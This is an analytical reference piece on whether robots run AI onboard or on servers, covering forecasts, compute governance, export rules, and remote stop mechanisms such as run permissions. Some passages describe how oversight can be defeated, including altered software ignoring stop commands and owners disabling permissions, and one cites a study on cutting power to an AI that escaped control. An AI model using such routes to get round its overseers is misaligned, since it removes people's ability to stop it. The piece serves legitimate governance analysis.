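Joe Madden, founder of the telecoms research firm Mobile Experts, argues in Fierce Network's *Physical AI's network demands are telco opportunities* that good onboard AI would make cheap robots too expensive, so their AI will have to run in the network. Madden estimates that a smarter food delivery robot would need a $10,000 computer and that the robot's price would rise from $500 to $50,000. Mobile Experts suggests in its report that robots priced below about $2,000 may need the network for inference or training data.

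Madden's prices are too high. A T4000 costs $2,999, and even a $10,000 computer would account for only a fifth of the increase. But the argument still holds at lower prices, because adding a T4000 would make the $500 robot seven times as expensive.

The same forecast also gives a reason for doubt. Mobile Experts estimates that demand for uploads could exceed the capacity of mobile networks in 2029 and then grow by 20–25% a year, more than doubling by 2033. A network short of upload capacity would struggle to carry continuous video from millions of robots. Madden also concedes that operators can't easily guarantee a signal everywhere, and that putting computers at the base of every mobile tower may not make commercial sense until 2035. Telecoms companies promoted a similar idea in the 2010s but earned little from it.

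Other forecasts favour a hybrid. Mainelli and Ma expect devices to handle continuous perception and coordinate tasks, while the cloud does the heavy reasoning. They write about AI agents on all kinds of devices, especially PCs, and treat robots as a later step. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also favours a hybrid, because a cloud round trip of about 100 ms is too slow for the fast control loop.

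Some roboticists expect home robots to run their AI onboard, and Sunday seems to expect this too, since it reportedly switched to an onboard model. Sunday planned to place its robot, Memo, with families in autumn 2026, which would test this approach outside the homes it had picked for an evaluation.

But Memo's best results are for folding laundry, the kind of narrow job that Chiam and colleagues also expect to run onboard. Sunday is teaching the same model to vacuum, tidy toys and make coffee, and as of July 2026 it had not measured how reliably the model does these chores. A robot that can do each chore locally might still benefit from a remote planner when someone asks it to get the house ready for guests.

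### A forecast for five settings

The table gives the chance that each arrangement will be the most common in each setting, first in 2030 and then in 2033. The probabilities are estimates based on judgement, made for this reference. They cover working robots that use a VLA, a world action model or a language model that plans, so they leave out most robot vacuums and factory arms that follow fixed programs. "Streets" means delivery and patrol robots, not cars. A server can be on-site or in a data center.

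| Setting | Everything onboard | Plans from a server, movements onboard | Movements from a server | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 45% → 35% | 35% → 50% | 20% → 15% | How often a robot's job changes |
| Warehouses | 40% → 30% | 35% → 50% | 25% → 20% | Quality of the wireless network |
| Homes | 40% → 30% | 50% → 65% | 10% → 5% | How many chores a small planner can handle |
| Streets | 65% → 55% | 30% → 40% | 5% → 5% | What the robot can safely do without a signal |
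| Remote sites | 85% → 80% | 14% → 19% | 1% → 1% | Whether an affordable connection exists |

A factory robot that loads the same machine every day has little use for a large planner, and onboard and shared computing cost about the same for factories that run VLAs. If manufacturers start moving robots between jobs every few hours, a shared planner becomes more attractive, and it would probably run in the same building. According to Fierce Network, many large industrial customers already buy private 5G networks and their own racks of computers because they want tight control of their data. On-site servers have perhaps a 75% chance of doing most of the offboard computing for factory robots in 2033.

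Warehouses are the best place to control robots' movements from a server, because many similar robots work there at once. X Square Robot already runs hundreds of working robots this way. The risk is losing the connection, because tall metal shelves block radio signals and the robots keep switching between access points. Warehouse owners who pay for excellent coverage can have their robots share processors, but those with ordinary Wi-Fi will want robots that keep moving when the connection fails.

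Home robots are the hardest to predict. Most homes have a connection, requests vary widely, and each robot sits idle for much of the day, so renting a data-center planner by the request could cost little. People already accept remote AI on phones and smart speakers when it works better. But early home robots will do only a few chores, and a small onboard planner may be enough for those. Servers probably won't control the robots' movements, since home Wi-Fi is unreliable and leading VLAs already fit on a robot.

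A street robot has to handle traffic even when it loses its signal. Madden points out that a delivery robot that can't tell oncoming traffic from blowing leaves can always stop and wait, but this delays the food. Stopping halfway across a road may also be unsafe. A street robot will therefore need enough onboard skill to reach a safe place, and once its maker has paid for that, a remote planner adds less value. Cheap delivery robots are the most likely exception.

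Mines, farms and offshore platforms often have no usable network. Google DeepMind's offline model, On-Device 2, can adapt to a new type of robot from fewer than 200 examples, which suits the unusual machines these sites use. Cheaper satellite links could let some of these machines occasionally use a remote planner.

A remote planner becomes more likely in every setting between 2030 and 2033, assuming that robots take on more varied work faster than onboard memory speeds up. This forecast could be wrong if small planners soon become good enough for nearly everything people ask of robots, because a better remote model would then add little.

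Across all five settings together, there is about an 85% chance that robots will make most of their movement decisions onboard in 2033. The chance that servers will do more than half of the computing is lower, at about 30% in 2030 and 45% in 2033, because that would probably require most robots to use a large remote planner regularly.

### What would change the forecast

Some developments would change these numbers a lot. The last column lists estimates of how much each would change one figure for 2033, which are again this reference's own judgement.

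| Observation | Change in the 2033 probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030, a module at about Thor's price reads memory at 1,000 GB/s | Homes, everything onboard: 30% → 50% |
| VLAs with over 50 billion parameters clearly outperform small ones at physical tasks | Factories, movements from a server: 15% → 35% |
| A good hosted planner costs less than 10 cents per hour of robot work | Homes, plans from a server: 65% → 75% |
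| Mobile networks run short of upload capacity in 2029 | Streets, everything onboard: 55% → 70% |
| A failure at one hosted service stops thousands of robots at once | Warehouses, everything onboard: 30% → 45% |

Memory speed comes first because it limits which planner a robot can run onboard. If it kept growing at the recent rate of about 10% a year, the best robot module would read about 400 GB/s in 2030, so 1,000 GB/s would be a clear break from the trend.

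The evidence on model size is mixed. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that open VLAs now range from about 1 billion to 55 billion parameters. The largest would run very slowly on a Thor. But some world models are shrinking. topicqueue's *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot* describes Cosmos 3 Edge, an open-weight model from July 2026 that has 4 billion parameters and produces 32 actions per run. Nvidia reports that it runs at about 15 Hz on a Thor. The larger DreamZero took 19 seconds per run on the same chip. If models like Cosmos 3 Edge work as well as larger ones, video prediction will no longer be a strong reason to use a server.

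Hosted planners have to compete with the cost of a better onboard computer. Suppose a remote planner lets the maker of a home robot install a T4000 instead of a T5000, which saves $2,000. If the robot works three hours a day for five years, the saving is:

$2,000 ÷ 5,475 hours = 37 cents an hour

A hosted planner that costs more than that would have to do the job better to justify its price. The first public price lists for hosted models should help show whether hosted planners do cost more.

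Wireless reliability matters most for robots that move around. The most useful evidence would be how often working robots stall because replies from the data center arrive late, but robot makers rarely publish this. If mobile network operators guaranteed a maximum delay and paid compensation when they missed it, robots on streets would be more likely to use a planner in a data center.

A hack could push the split in either direction. If attackers broke into a hosted service and took control of a whole fleet, customers would want robots that can work without a hosted service. If attackers took over robots that run everything onboard, and nobody could stop them remotely, governments might require every robot to keep a live connection. Models could still run onboard under that rule, but they would lose one of their main advantages, which is that the robot can keep working when the network is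 down.

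## What can controls on computing power reach if robots think onboard?

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it runs on. If robots run their models onboard, compute governance can still cover how those models are trained, but it loses most of its control over how people use them.

### Why data centers are easier to oversee

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for overseeing AI through computing power. A large AI project is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips more easily than files, which anyone can copy. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies make the chips. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, TSMC manufactured most of the advanced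 chips, and only ASML built the machines that TSMC depended on.

A government can require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large computing jobs. It can also deny chips to a developer that breaks the rules. After an incident, a regulator could require the company hosting a model to shut it down and identify who was using it.

Sastry and colleagues expected these controls to work better on training than on finished models, because running one copy of a finished model takes relatively little hardware and is very hard to detect. Two of their other expectations fit robots poorly. They thought the most powerful models would stay in data centers anyway, but leading VLAs such as π0.5 already run on a Thor. They also thought no single actor would control most of the AI chips in devices such as phones, but a robot maker that can update its whole fleet has some control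 over every chip in it.

### What onboard computing changes

A government can track large chip purchases and training runs whether robots run their models onboard or in data centers, because that choice doesn't change how developers train the models. Other tools depend on a company hosting the model.

| Tool | If a data center runs the model | If the robot runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of training | Works | Works equally well |
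| Customer checks | The host can check every account, and repeat the check later | The seller can check the first buyer, but not someone who buys the robot second-hand |
| Usage limits | The host can count requests and cap them | The robot's own software has to count, and the owner may be able to change it |
| Cutting off access | The host stops answering | The maker needs to have built in a way to stop the robot |
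| Recalling a model | The host replaces its own copies | The maker has to update every robot |

Suppose a maker with 10,000 robots discovers that its model sometimes mistakes a child's hand for a toy. If the model runs in a data center, the host could withdraw it from all of them within minutes. If it runs onboard and 3% of the robots are offline, 300 robots will keep the faulty model until they reconnect.

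In a hybrid system, the company hosting the planner can refuse a dangerous request and close the customer's account. But the action layer on the robot still works, and the owner might connect it to another planner, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which anyone can download and which fits on an Nvidia Thor.

Tools for overseeing hosted models are fairly advanced. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a technically capable state that ran the model itself. One researcher made the ratings, and a second checked seven of them. The evidence came from four commercial vendors, so the results apply to hosted robot models. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

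### Jetson Thor under US export rules

Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance, so they are a good test of whether it reaches robot chips. The US scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines. In terms of the figures on a datasheet, it is:

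TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits per number

The formula uses a chip's dense speed, meaning its speed when it does every calculation. Nvidia's figure of 2,070 trillion for the Thor T5000 is a sparse speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a model because they are zero. The dense speed is half of that:

1,035 × 4 bits = 4,140

The rule covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre. Chiam and colleagues put the area of a Jetson-class chip at about 400 mm²:

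4,140 ÷ 400 mm² = 10.4 per mm²

The limit is 5.92, so the rule would cover Thor if Nvidia sold it for data centers. But the rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 and aren't designed or marketed for data centers, and Thor appears to qualify. This is a calculation from published figures, not an official classification, and separate rules on military or blacklisted buyers can still apply.

| Chip or limit | TPP |
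|---|---|
| Jetson T4000 | 2,400 |
| RTX 5080, a gaming card | 3,600 |
| Jetson T5000 | 4,140 |
| **Exemption for chips not meant for data centers ends** | **4,800** |
| H200, a data center processor | 15,800 |
| **Case-by-case review of sales to China ends** | **21,000** |
| B300, at 14 times a Thor | 58,000 |

The limit of 21,000 comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January, officials have considered applications to sell chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if the chips are below this limit and their memory is slow enough.

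A successor to Thor that was only 16% faster would lose the exemption, though it might still qualify for a licence exception. The government could lower the limit to cover today's robot chips, but a limit low enough to cover the T4000 would also cover the RTX 5080. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls.

In November 2026 the US extended its controls to rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export controlled chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP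 to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The main changes the law firm lists don't include new performance limits for individual chips.

A B300 can serve seven robots running DreamZero, so the limit works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 58,000 = 207 B300s

207 × 7 = about 1,450 robots

A Chinese company that used B300s abroad to run DreamZero for more robots than that would exceed the limit. If it instead sold a million robots that each ran a smaller model on a Thor, the robots would together have 345 times the computing power the limit allows, but none of it would count toward the limit. The rule therefore gives Chinese robot makers a reason to choose onboard computing, which is harder to oversee.

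### Could a million robots train a frontier model?

At Chiam and colleagues' ratio of about 14 Thors to one B300, a million Thors are equivalent to:

1,000,000 ÷ 14 = about 71,000 B300s

That is as much computing power as a very large data center has, but in memory speed the robots would match only about 34,000 B300s.

In theory, these robots could train a frontier model. Thor can do about 259 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. A million Thors running at 30% of that speed could do 10^26 operations in 15 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size.

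In practice, the Thors would spend most of their time waiting for each other. During training, each computer works out how the model's parameters should change, and the computers then combine their results before the next step. For a model with 5 billion parameters, the results take up 10 GB at 16-bit precision. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need:

80,000 megabits ÷ 20 megabits/s = 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes

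A Blackwell processor can send 10 GB to its neighbours in about a hundredth of a second.

Engineers can make computers combine their results less often. Combining them once every 500 steps would add an average of only 8 seconds of upload time per step, so many robots might be able to train a small model together. But a frontier model with two trillion parameters has 4,000 GB of weights at 16 bits. At least 32 Thors would be needed just to hold one copy, and training needs several times more memory. Those Thors would also have to exchange intermediate results within every step, and home connections are far too slow for that. Robots also move around, switch off and run out of battery, which could interrupt training.

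Training would be hard to hide from the robots' owners too. A Thor running at full power all day uses about 3 kWh, and the uploads would slow the home's internet connection. A developer trying to avoid oversight would probably do better to rent data center chips under a false name.

Scattered robot chips therefore pose little threat to the oversight of frontier training. Running finished models on them is much easier than training, because the robots don't need to exchange anything and all million of them can work at once.

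### Would the EU AI Act or the US bills cover a robot model?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. As Ansari points out, the threshold doesn't cover inference.

A common estimate for language models, which is only rough for models that generate video, is:

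training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Model | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| π0.7, 5 billion parameters | 333 trillion |
| DreamZero, 14 billion parameters | 119 trillion |
| Enlarged π0, 81 billion parameters | 21 trillion |

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so π0.7 and DreamZero are almost certainly far below the threshold. The enlarged π0, a hypothetical model too large to fit on a Thor at 16 bits, could plausibly exceed it. The threshold is therefore more likely to apply to robot models that need a server than to those that run onboard.

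Other parts of the Act could apply to a small robot model. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even below the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. A VLA that outputs its subtasks as text might qualify, and its developer would then have to document it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system does, so they can cover AI that keeps a machine safe wherever the model runs.

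Distillation makes training compute a weaker guide to what a robot can do, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. A robot might carry a 5-billion-parameter model that falls below the training-compute threshold but has skills distilled from a larger model that passed it.

The same paper recommends including inference in measures of a model's potential. For robots, that would add little. The 3-billion-parameter onboard model in the forecast's example does 48 trillion operations a second. Over 24,000 working hours, that comes to 4.1 × 10^21 operations, about 1/2,400 of the EU threshold. A million such robots would together perform about 400 times the threshold, but a regulator could learn as much by counting the robots.

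In the US, members of Congress made three main proposals on frontier AI in 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December. They target the most advanced models, so a robot model with 5 to 14 billion parameters would probably fall outside them, by a margin that depends on the final definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A large hosted planner is more likely to be covered, so the congressional proposals could still affect the planning layer of a hybrid robot.

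### RAND's case for less onboard computing

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that attackers could take control of many robots at once. Their worst case involves robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A single hack or software update might turn such robots against people. In one scenario, robots and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while self-driving vehicles block the roads.

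To reduce this risk, they borrow a cybersecurity principle called least functionality. A robot should have only the hardware, software and processing power that its job requires. They argue that a robot without the hardware for a large AGI model is "likely less useful to an AGI-enabled adversary".

Limiting a robot's onboard computing power works best if an attacker can't use computing power elsewhere. A robot with a small computer may depend on a server for anything difficult. An attacker who took over its connection could run a model of any size in a data center and send plans to the robot. Breaking into the server could be even worse, because that server might serve thousands of robots.

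A small onboard computer makes a hijacked robot easier to stop once somebody notices the attack. Cutting the connection would soon leave the robot without new plans, whereas a robot with a large computer could carry on with a model that the attacker had already loaded. But applying least functionality this way can also make a robot easier to hijack, because the robot relies more on its connection.

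Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless reception on mobile robots except from authorised control sources, mainly through an encrypted channel for a human controller or a supervising authority. Taken literally, this would rule out remote inference, because a model in a data center is neither a human controller nor a supervising authority. The robot would then need all of its computing onboard, which conflicts with giving it as little onboard computing as possible.

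They present these policies as examples for particular settings, not as a package, so a regulator could use different ones in different places. A hospital with a well-protected network might allow only robots with small computers, while a chemical plant might require robots that work offline.

It is also hard to say how much computing power a job needs. A VLA needs fast memory to react in time, so limiting memory speed could make a robot clumsier and less safe. Limiting memory size would do less harm. Nvidia's planned T3000, for example, should run VLAs about as well as the T5000, but it could hold a 4-bit model with at most about 57 billion parameters, compared with 227 billion on the T5000.

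So a robot could lose three-quarters of its room for a general model and still move almost as well. Some general models would still fit, including the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and small models keep improving.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that almost any broad restriction on robots' abilities has an economic cost. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because companies could design robots that meet the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines.

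### Checking the chip, the model or the robot

One alternative is to build checks into the chips. A chip can show roughly where it is by sending a signed reply to a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 ms shows that the chip is at most 1,000 km away:

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

This could help officials find smuggled data center chips, which stay in one place and have fast wired connections. It works poorly for robots. On the crowded Wi-Fi network in Pohland and colleagues' test, the average round trip took nearly 25 ms, which would widen the radius to 2,500 km. Jiang and colleagues calculated 273 ms for a distant server over 4G, including computing time, and with that delay the robot could be anywhere on Earth. An offline robot couldn't reply. Thor also appears to be exempt from the main chip controls,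 so its location would matter less to export officials than an H200's.

A chip could instead refuse to run any model without a valid digital signature. This would address one of RAND's concerns, because an attacker who broke into a robot couldn't replace its model without stealing the signing key. But the chip would have to check all of its software, or an attacker could hide a model inside another program. A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, and it wouldn't stop someone from giving a signed model harmful instructions.

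The hardest question is who should sign the models. If makers sign their own, the system protects against hackers but not against a careless maker. If a regulator signs them, it could have to sign thousands of versions customised for individual customers. Researchers also buy robots to run their own software on them. A regulator could let registered researchers have unlocked robots, but some of those robots would probably end up with other people.

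Licensing AI models would raise the same question about customised versions. A regulator could license a base model and require a new review only when a customer uses it for a more dangerous job, such as lifting patients instead of folding towels. The job would be a better guide to physical risk than training compute, but this approach would require tests of how models behave in robots.

Licensing robots looks more practical, because robots share some of the properties that make data center chips easy to control. Sellers can refuse to supply robots, officials can count them, and inspectors can measure their weight, speed and grip strength. Robots already need FCC authorisation, and a robot licence could add stricter conditions for stronger machines and more sensitive places, as Vermeer and colleagues recommend. A humanoid in a nursery might need signed software and a tested way to stop it,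 while a robot vacuum would face far fewer requirements.

Open weights make all of these controls harder to enforce. Physical Intelligence can't recall copies of π0 that people have downloaded. Ansari finds that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, though controls outside it can survive. This is a reason to put controls on the robot, since a commercial humanoid that accepts only signed software would reject an altered copy of π0.

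Export law doesn't fill this gap. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of some advanced models, but it covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so it would have exempted an open robot model like π0. The government announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control in November 2026.

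A robot licence wouldn't reach everyone either. Someone could still run π0 on a gaming card at home and use it to control a pair of $300 SO-101 arms. But small robot arms fixed to a table can do far less harm than a humanoid that can leave the house.

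## Can a robot be stopped from a distance?

A maker can build a robot that stops on remote command whether its AI runs onboard or in a data center, but neither location provides that ability by itself. People use "kill switch" for four different things, and a robot may have all of them or none.

| Type of switch | Who acts | What the robot does next | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Anyone close enough to press it | Stops, safely if the maker planned for it | Nobody can reach it |
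| Stop command | The owner, the maker or a remote supervisor | Receives the message, then stops | The message never arrives, or altered software ignores it |
| Switching off the remote model | The company that hosts the model | Runs out of instructions, then follows its local routine | Local software carries on |
| Run permission that lapses | Nobody has to: the issuer just stops renewing it | Stops when the time runs out | A network fault stops healthy robots |

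Suppose a humanoid is carrying a pan of hot water across a kitchen when its maker learns of a dangerous fault. A stop button helps only if someone is in the kitchen to press it. A remote command works only if the robot is online at that moment. If the maker switches off a remote planner, the robot may still finish crossing the room. A run permission that expires unless renewed will stop the robot within a known time even if no message gets through, but it will also stop a robot with no fault if a Wi-Fi failure prevents renewal.

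### Why cutting the power is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

| Category | Power to the motors | Arm bolted to the floor | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes lock the joints | Falls |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Slows smoothly and stops | Can sit or kneel first |
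| 2 | Stays on | Holds its position | Stands still, still balancing |

A humanoid falls over in a category 0 stop because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require a robot to update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the section on movement, says in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) that a humanoid below that rate can hardly move at all.

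The fall itself can hurt someone. If a robot of height L toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at:

speed = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) = 7.1 m/s

That is about 25 km/h for a robot 1.7 metres tall. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, so its head would land more slowly, but a heavy machine and the hot water would still fall on anyone beside it.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company ran into this problem with its humanoid, Digit. By its third generation, the robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility solved this by putting a separate safety computer onboard and adding a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if it loses contact. Even the emergency button now leaves the motors powered until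 the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

The newest version, Digit 5, can also sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that it avoids people, stops or sits, depending on the situation. An onboard Nvidia chip detects people, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a server. Sitting is a good way to end a stop because a seated robot can switch off its motors without toppling.

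The safety computer can fail too, though rarely. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that Digit's safety functions meet "performance level d", an engineering grade that allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. For 100,000 robots that each work 4,800 hours a year, that comes to:

480 million hours × 1 in 10 million = 48 failures a year

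480 million hours × 1 in 1 million = 480 failures a year

Most of these would do no harm, because a broken stop matters only if someone needs it before a check finds the fault.

### Standards that are still missing

No finished international standard covers this problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In July 2025, Automation World reported that it should be complete within four years. But it will apply only to industrial sites closed to the public. Home robots fall under other standards, such as ISO 13482.

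ISO is also revising its rules for personal care robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed update covers hazards and risk assessment but includes no limits or test methods. So a factory may be able to buy a humanoid with a standardised way of stopping years before a family can, although the family is less likely to have fences or trained staff. The Robot Report notes that a study group from the engineering association IEEE has called for measures of stability and standards for how humanoids respond to a fall.

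Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. A remote stop needs both, since a forged command could make a robot halt at a dangerous moment.

China may move faster. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that its industry ministry proposed nine mandatory humanoid standards in early December, on subjects including mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording. The "one-click" switch in the ethics proposal turns off only the robot's emotional mode. A proposed tamper-proof identifier could be more useful in an emergency because it would help officials send a stop command to the right robot. Separate research guidelines call for "safety and controllability with human oversight", according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical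 guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

### Switching off a remote model

If the company hosting a robot's model stops answering the robot's requests, the effect depends on the software the robot carries. As in an outage, a fully remote robot soon runs out of movements to carry out, but a hybrid one can finish its current subtask, such as taking a pan to the stove.

The split model that Peng and colleagues built could continue for longer because its local half never waits for the cloud. If the host permanently cut the connection, the arm would keep working from the last features it had received unless someone had added a time limit. Wang and colleagues' design goes further by letting a robot switch to a cautious local model when the network fails.

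A robot can't tell a deliberate shutdown of its server from a network failure, because it receives nothing in either case. Anything that helps the robot keep working through an outage also makes it harder to stop by switching off the server. A maker can avoid this by having the server send a stop command before it shuts down, but then the stop depends on that command rather than on where the model runs.

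Even switching off the server may take time if its operator can't or won't help. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and in two recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The paper considers a court order the more realistic route if a company refuses to act.

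A cooperative operator can be much quicker. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That system covers jobs in OpenAI's own data centers, where the computers stay in one place, have wired connections and can stop without any risk of falling on someone. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s, the Chinese standards' suggested top speed near people, would travel 17.5 metres in 35 seconds and then need more time to put down the pan and sit.

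### A permission that runs out

A run permission makes stopping the default. The permission is a short message from the issuer containing the robot's identity, an expiry time and a digital signature. The robot's safety computer checks the signature and starts a timer. The robot requests a new permission every few seconds, and if none arrives before the current one expires, it makes a category 1 stop.

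This works just as well when all of the robot's AI runs onboard. Sending a permission of about 100 bytes every 30 seconds takes an average of 27 bits a second, while the compressed video in Pohland and colleagues' tests took 12 million. A link far too slow for remote inference could therefore still support a remote stop. Digit's internal safety network already uses the same principle over much shorter times. Its devices go into a safe state if valid messages stop arriving.

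The worst case occurs when the issuer decides to stop the robot just after renewing its permission:

longest time to stop = renewal interval + stopping time

Here the renewal interval is how long each permission lasts. If the interval is 30 seconds and the robot needs 5 seconds to sit down, it takes at most 35 seconds to stop, the same as OpenAI's figure. A stop command that gets through could stop the robot sooner, but the permission sets the limit for robots that the command can't reach.

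A short interval stops robots that have nothing wrong with them. If 100,000 robots each lose contact once a week for longer than the interval, the number of needless halts is:

100,000 ÷ 7 = about 14,000 a day

How quickly this number falls as the interval gets longer depends on how long outages last, which robot makers rarely publish. The table assumes that each robot has one outage a week lasting more than a minute, and that outages twice as long happen half as often. The robot moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 5 seconds to stop.

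| Renewal interval | Longest time to stop | Distance covered before stopping begins | Needless halts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 m | 86,000 |
| 30 seconds | 35 seconds | 15 m | 29,000 |
| 1 minute | 65 seconds | 30 m | 14,000 |
| 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | 300 m | 1,400 |
| 1 hour | About 1 hour | 1.8 km | 240 |

Robots that restart on their own when contact returns may lose only a few minutes. But if a person has to spend five minutes checking each halted robot, 14,000 halts a day would require about 150 people working eight-hour shifts.

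If one robot in a thousand needed a remote stop each year, the fleet would have 100 justified halts and 5.2 million needless ones. Owners would soon look for ways to disable the permission, and a maker whose customers complained might quietly lengthen the interval to a day.

### Fewer needless halts

A maker can reduce the problem by making permission for riskier abilities expire sooner. Permission to lift a person or use a knife might last ten seconds, while permission to walk slowly across an empty room might last ten minutes. When the shorter permission lapsed, the robot would put down what it was holding and wait instead of shutting down completely. But a robot halfway through lifting a patient can't safely let go, so it needs enough power and local intelligence to lower the patient first.

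An on-site server can also issue permissions. Suppose the maker gives a factory's server a permission that lasts an hour, and the server gives each robot one that lasts ten seconds. A short internet outage then stops nothing, and the factory's own staff can stop every robot within 15 seconds. But the maker may have to wait much longer:

maker's longest time to stop = 1 hour + 10 seconds + 5 seconds

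The maker has accepted slower remote stops in exchange for fewer halts. People in the building, who are most likely to see the danger, can still stop the robot quickly.

Neither change helps much if the issuer's own service fails for longer than the longest interval. All the robots that depend on it would then stop at nearly the same time. The maker could run several independent issuing servers, but each would give a thief another place to steal the signing key.

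The permission also has to be hard to remove. If the robot's main computer checks it, anyone who replaces the software can delete the check. A separate safety computer that controls power to the motors gives better protection, especially against a hacker who breaks in over the network. An owner with tools and time could still rewire the robot, so a run permission works better against faults and remote attacks than against a determined owner.

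### When the stop itself causes trouble

Stopping a robot can leave it in the wrong place, as happened with some Waymo cars in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and some cars sat in the road and added to the congestion.

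Those cars were waiting for remote helpers who had too many questions to answer; nobody had ordered the cars to stop. Waymo has about one remote helper for every 43 cars. If all 43 asked a question at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. A robot maker would have the same problem if it required a person to approve each restart after a robot's permission to run lapsed. The problem would be worst after a large outage, when the most robots need help.

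A robot can also stop for good because its maker runs out of money. Moxie, a small companion robot for children, used a language model in the cloud to hold conversations. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers that it was closing after a funding round failed and the $799 robots would probably stop working. The company later released software that let owners run their own replacement server.

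Moxie sits on a table, so losing its server was upsetting for children but not physically dangerous. Losing a care robot that someone relies on to get out of bed would be more serious. A run permission would make the problem worse for robots with onboard AI, because a missing permission would stop a robot that could otherwise keep working. Buyers could ask the maker to leave a spare signing key with a third party, which would take over the renewals if the maker closed.

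### What EU law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current Machinery Directive in January 2027, contains something close to a run permission. Where relevant, mobile machines that work autonomously must have a "supervisory function" that lets a supervisor remotely receive information from the machine and stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

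This rule applies wherever the AI runs, so a humanoid with all its models onboard may still need a live link to a supervisor. The rule's phrase "where relevant" could exclude some robots. A regulator would also have to decide whether a two-second Wi-Fi dropout makes the function inactive. The Regulation exempts many household appliances, and a maker might argue that a home robot is one of them.

A separate requirement addresses Agility's early problem. Losing power or a network connection must not lead to a dangerous situation, so a maker can't meet the supervision rule with a robot that collapses whenever the link fails.

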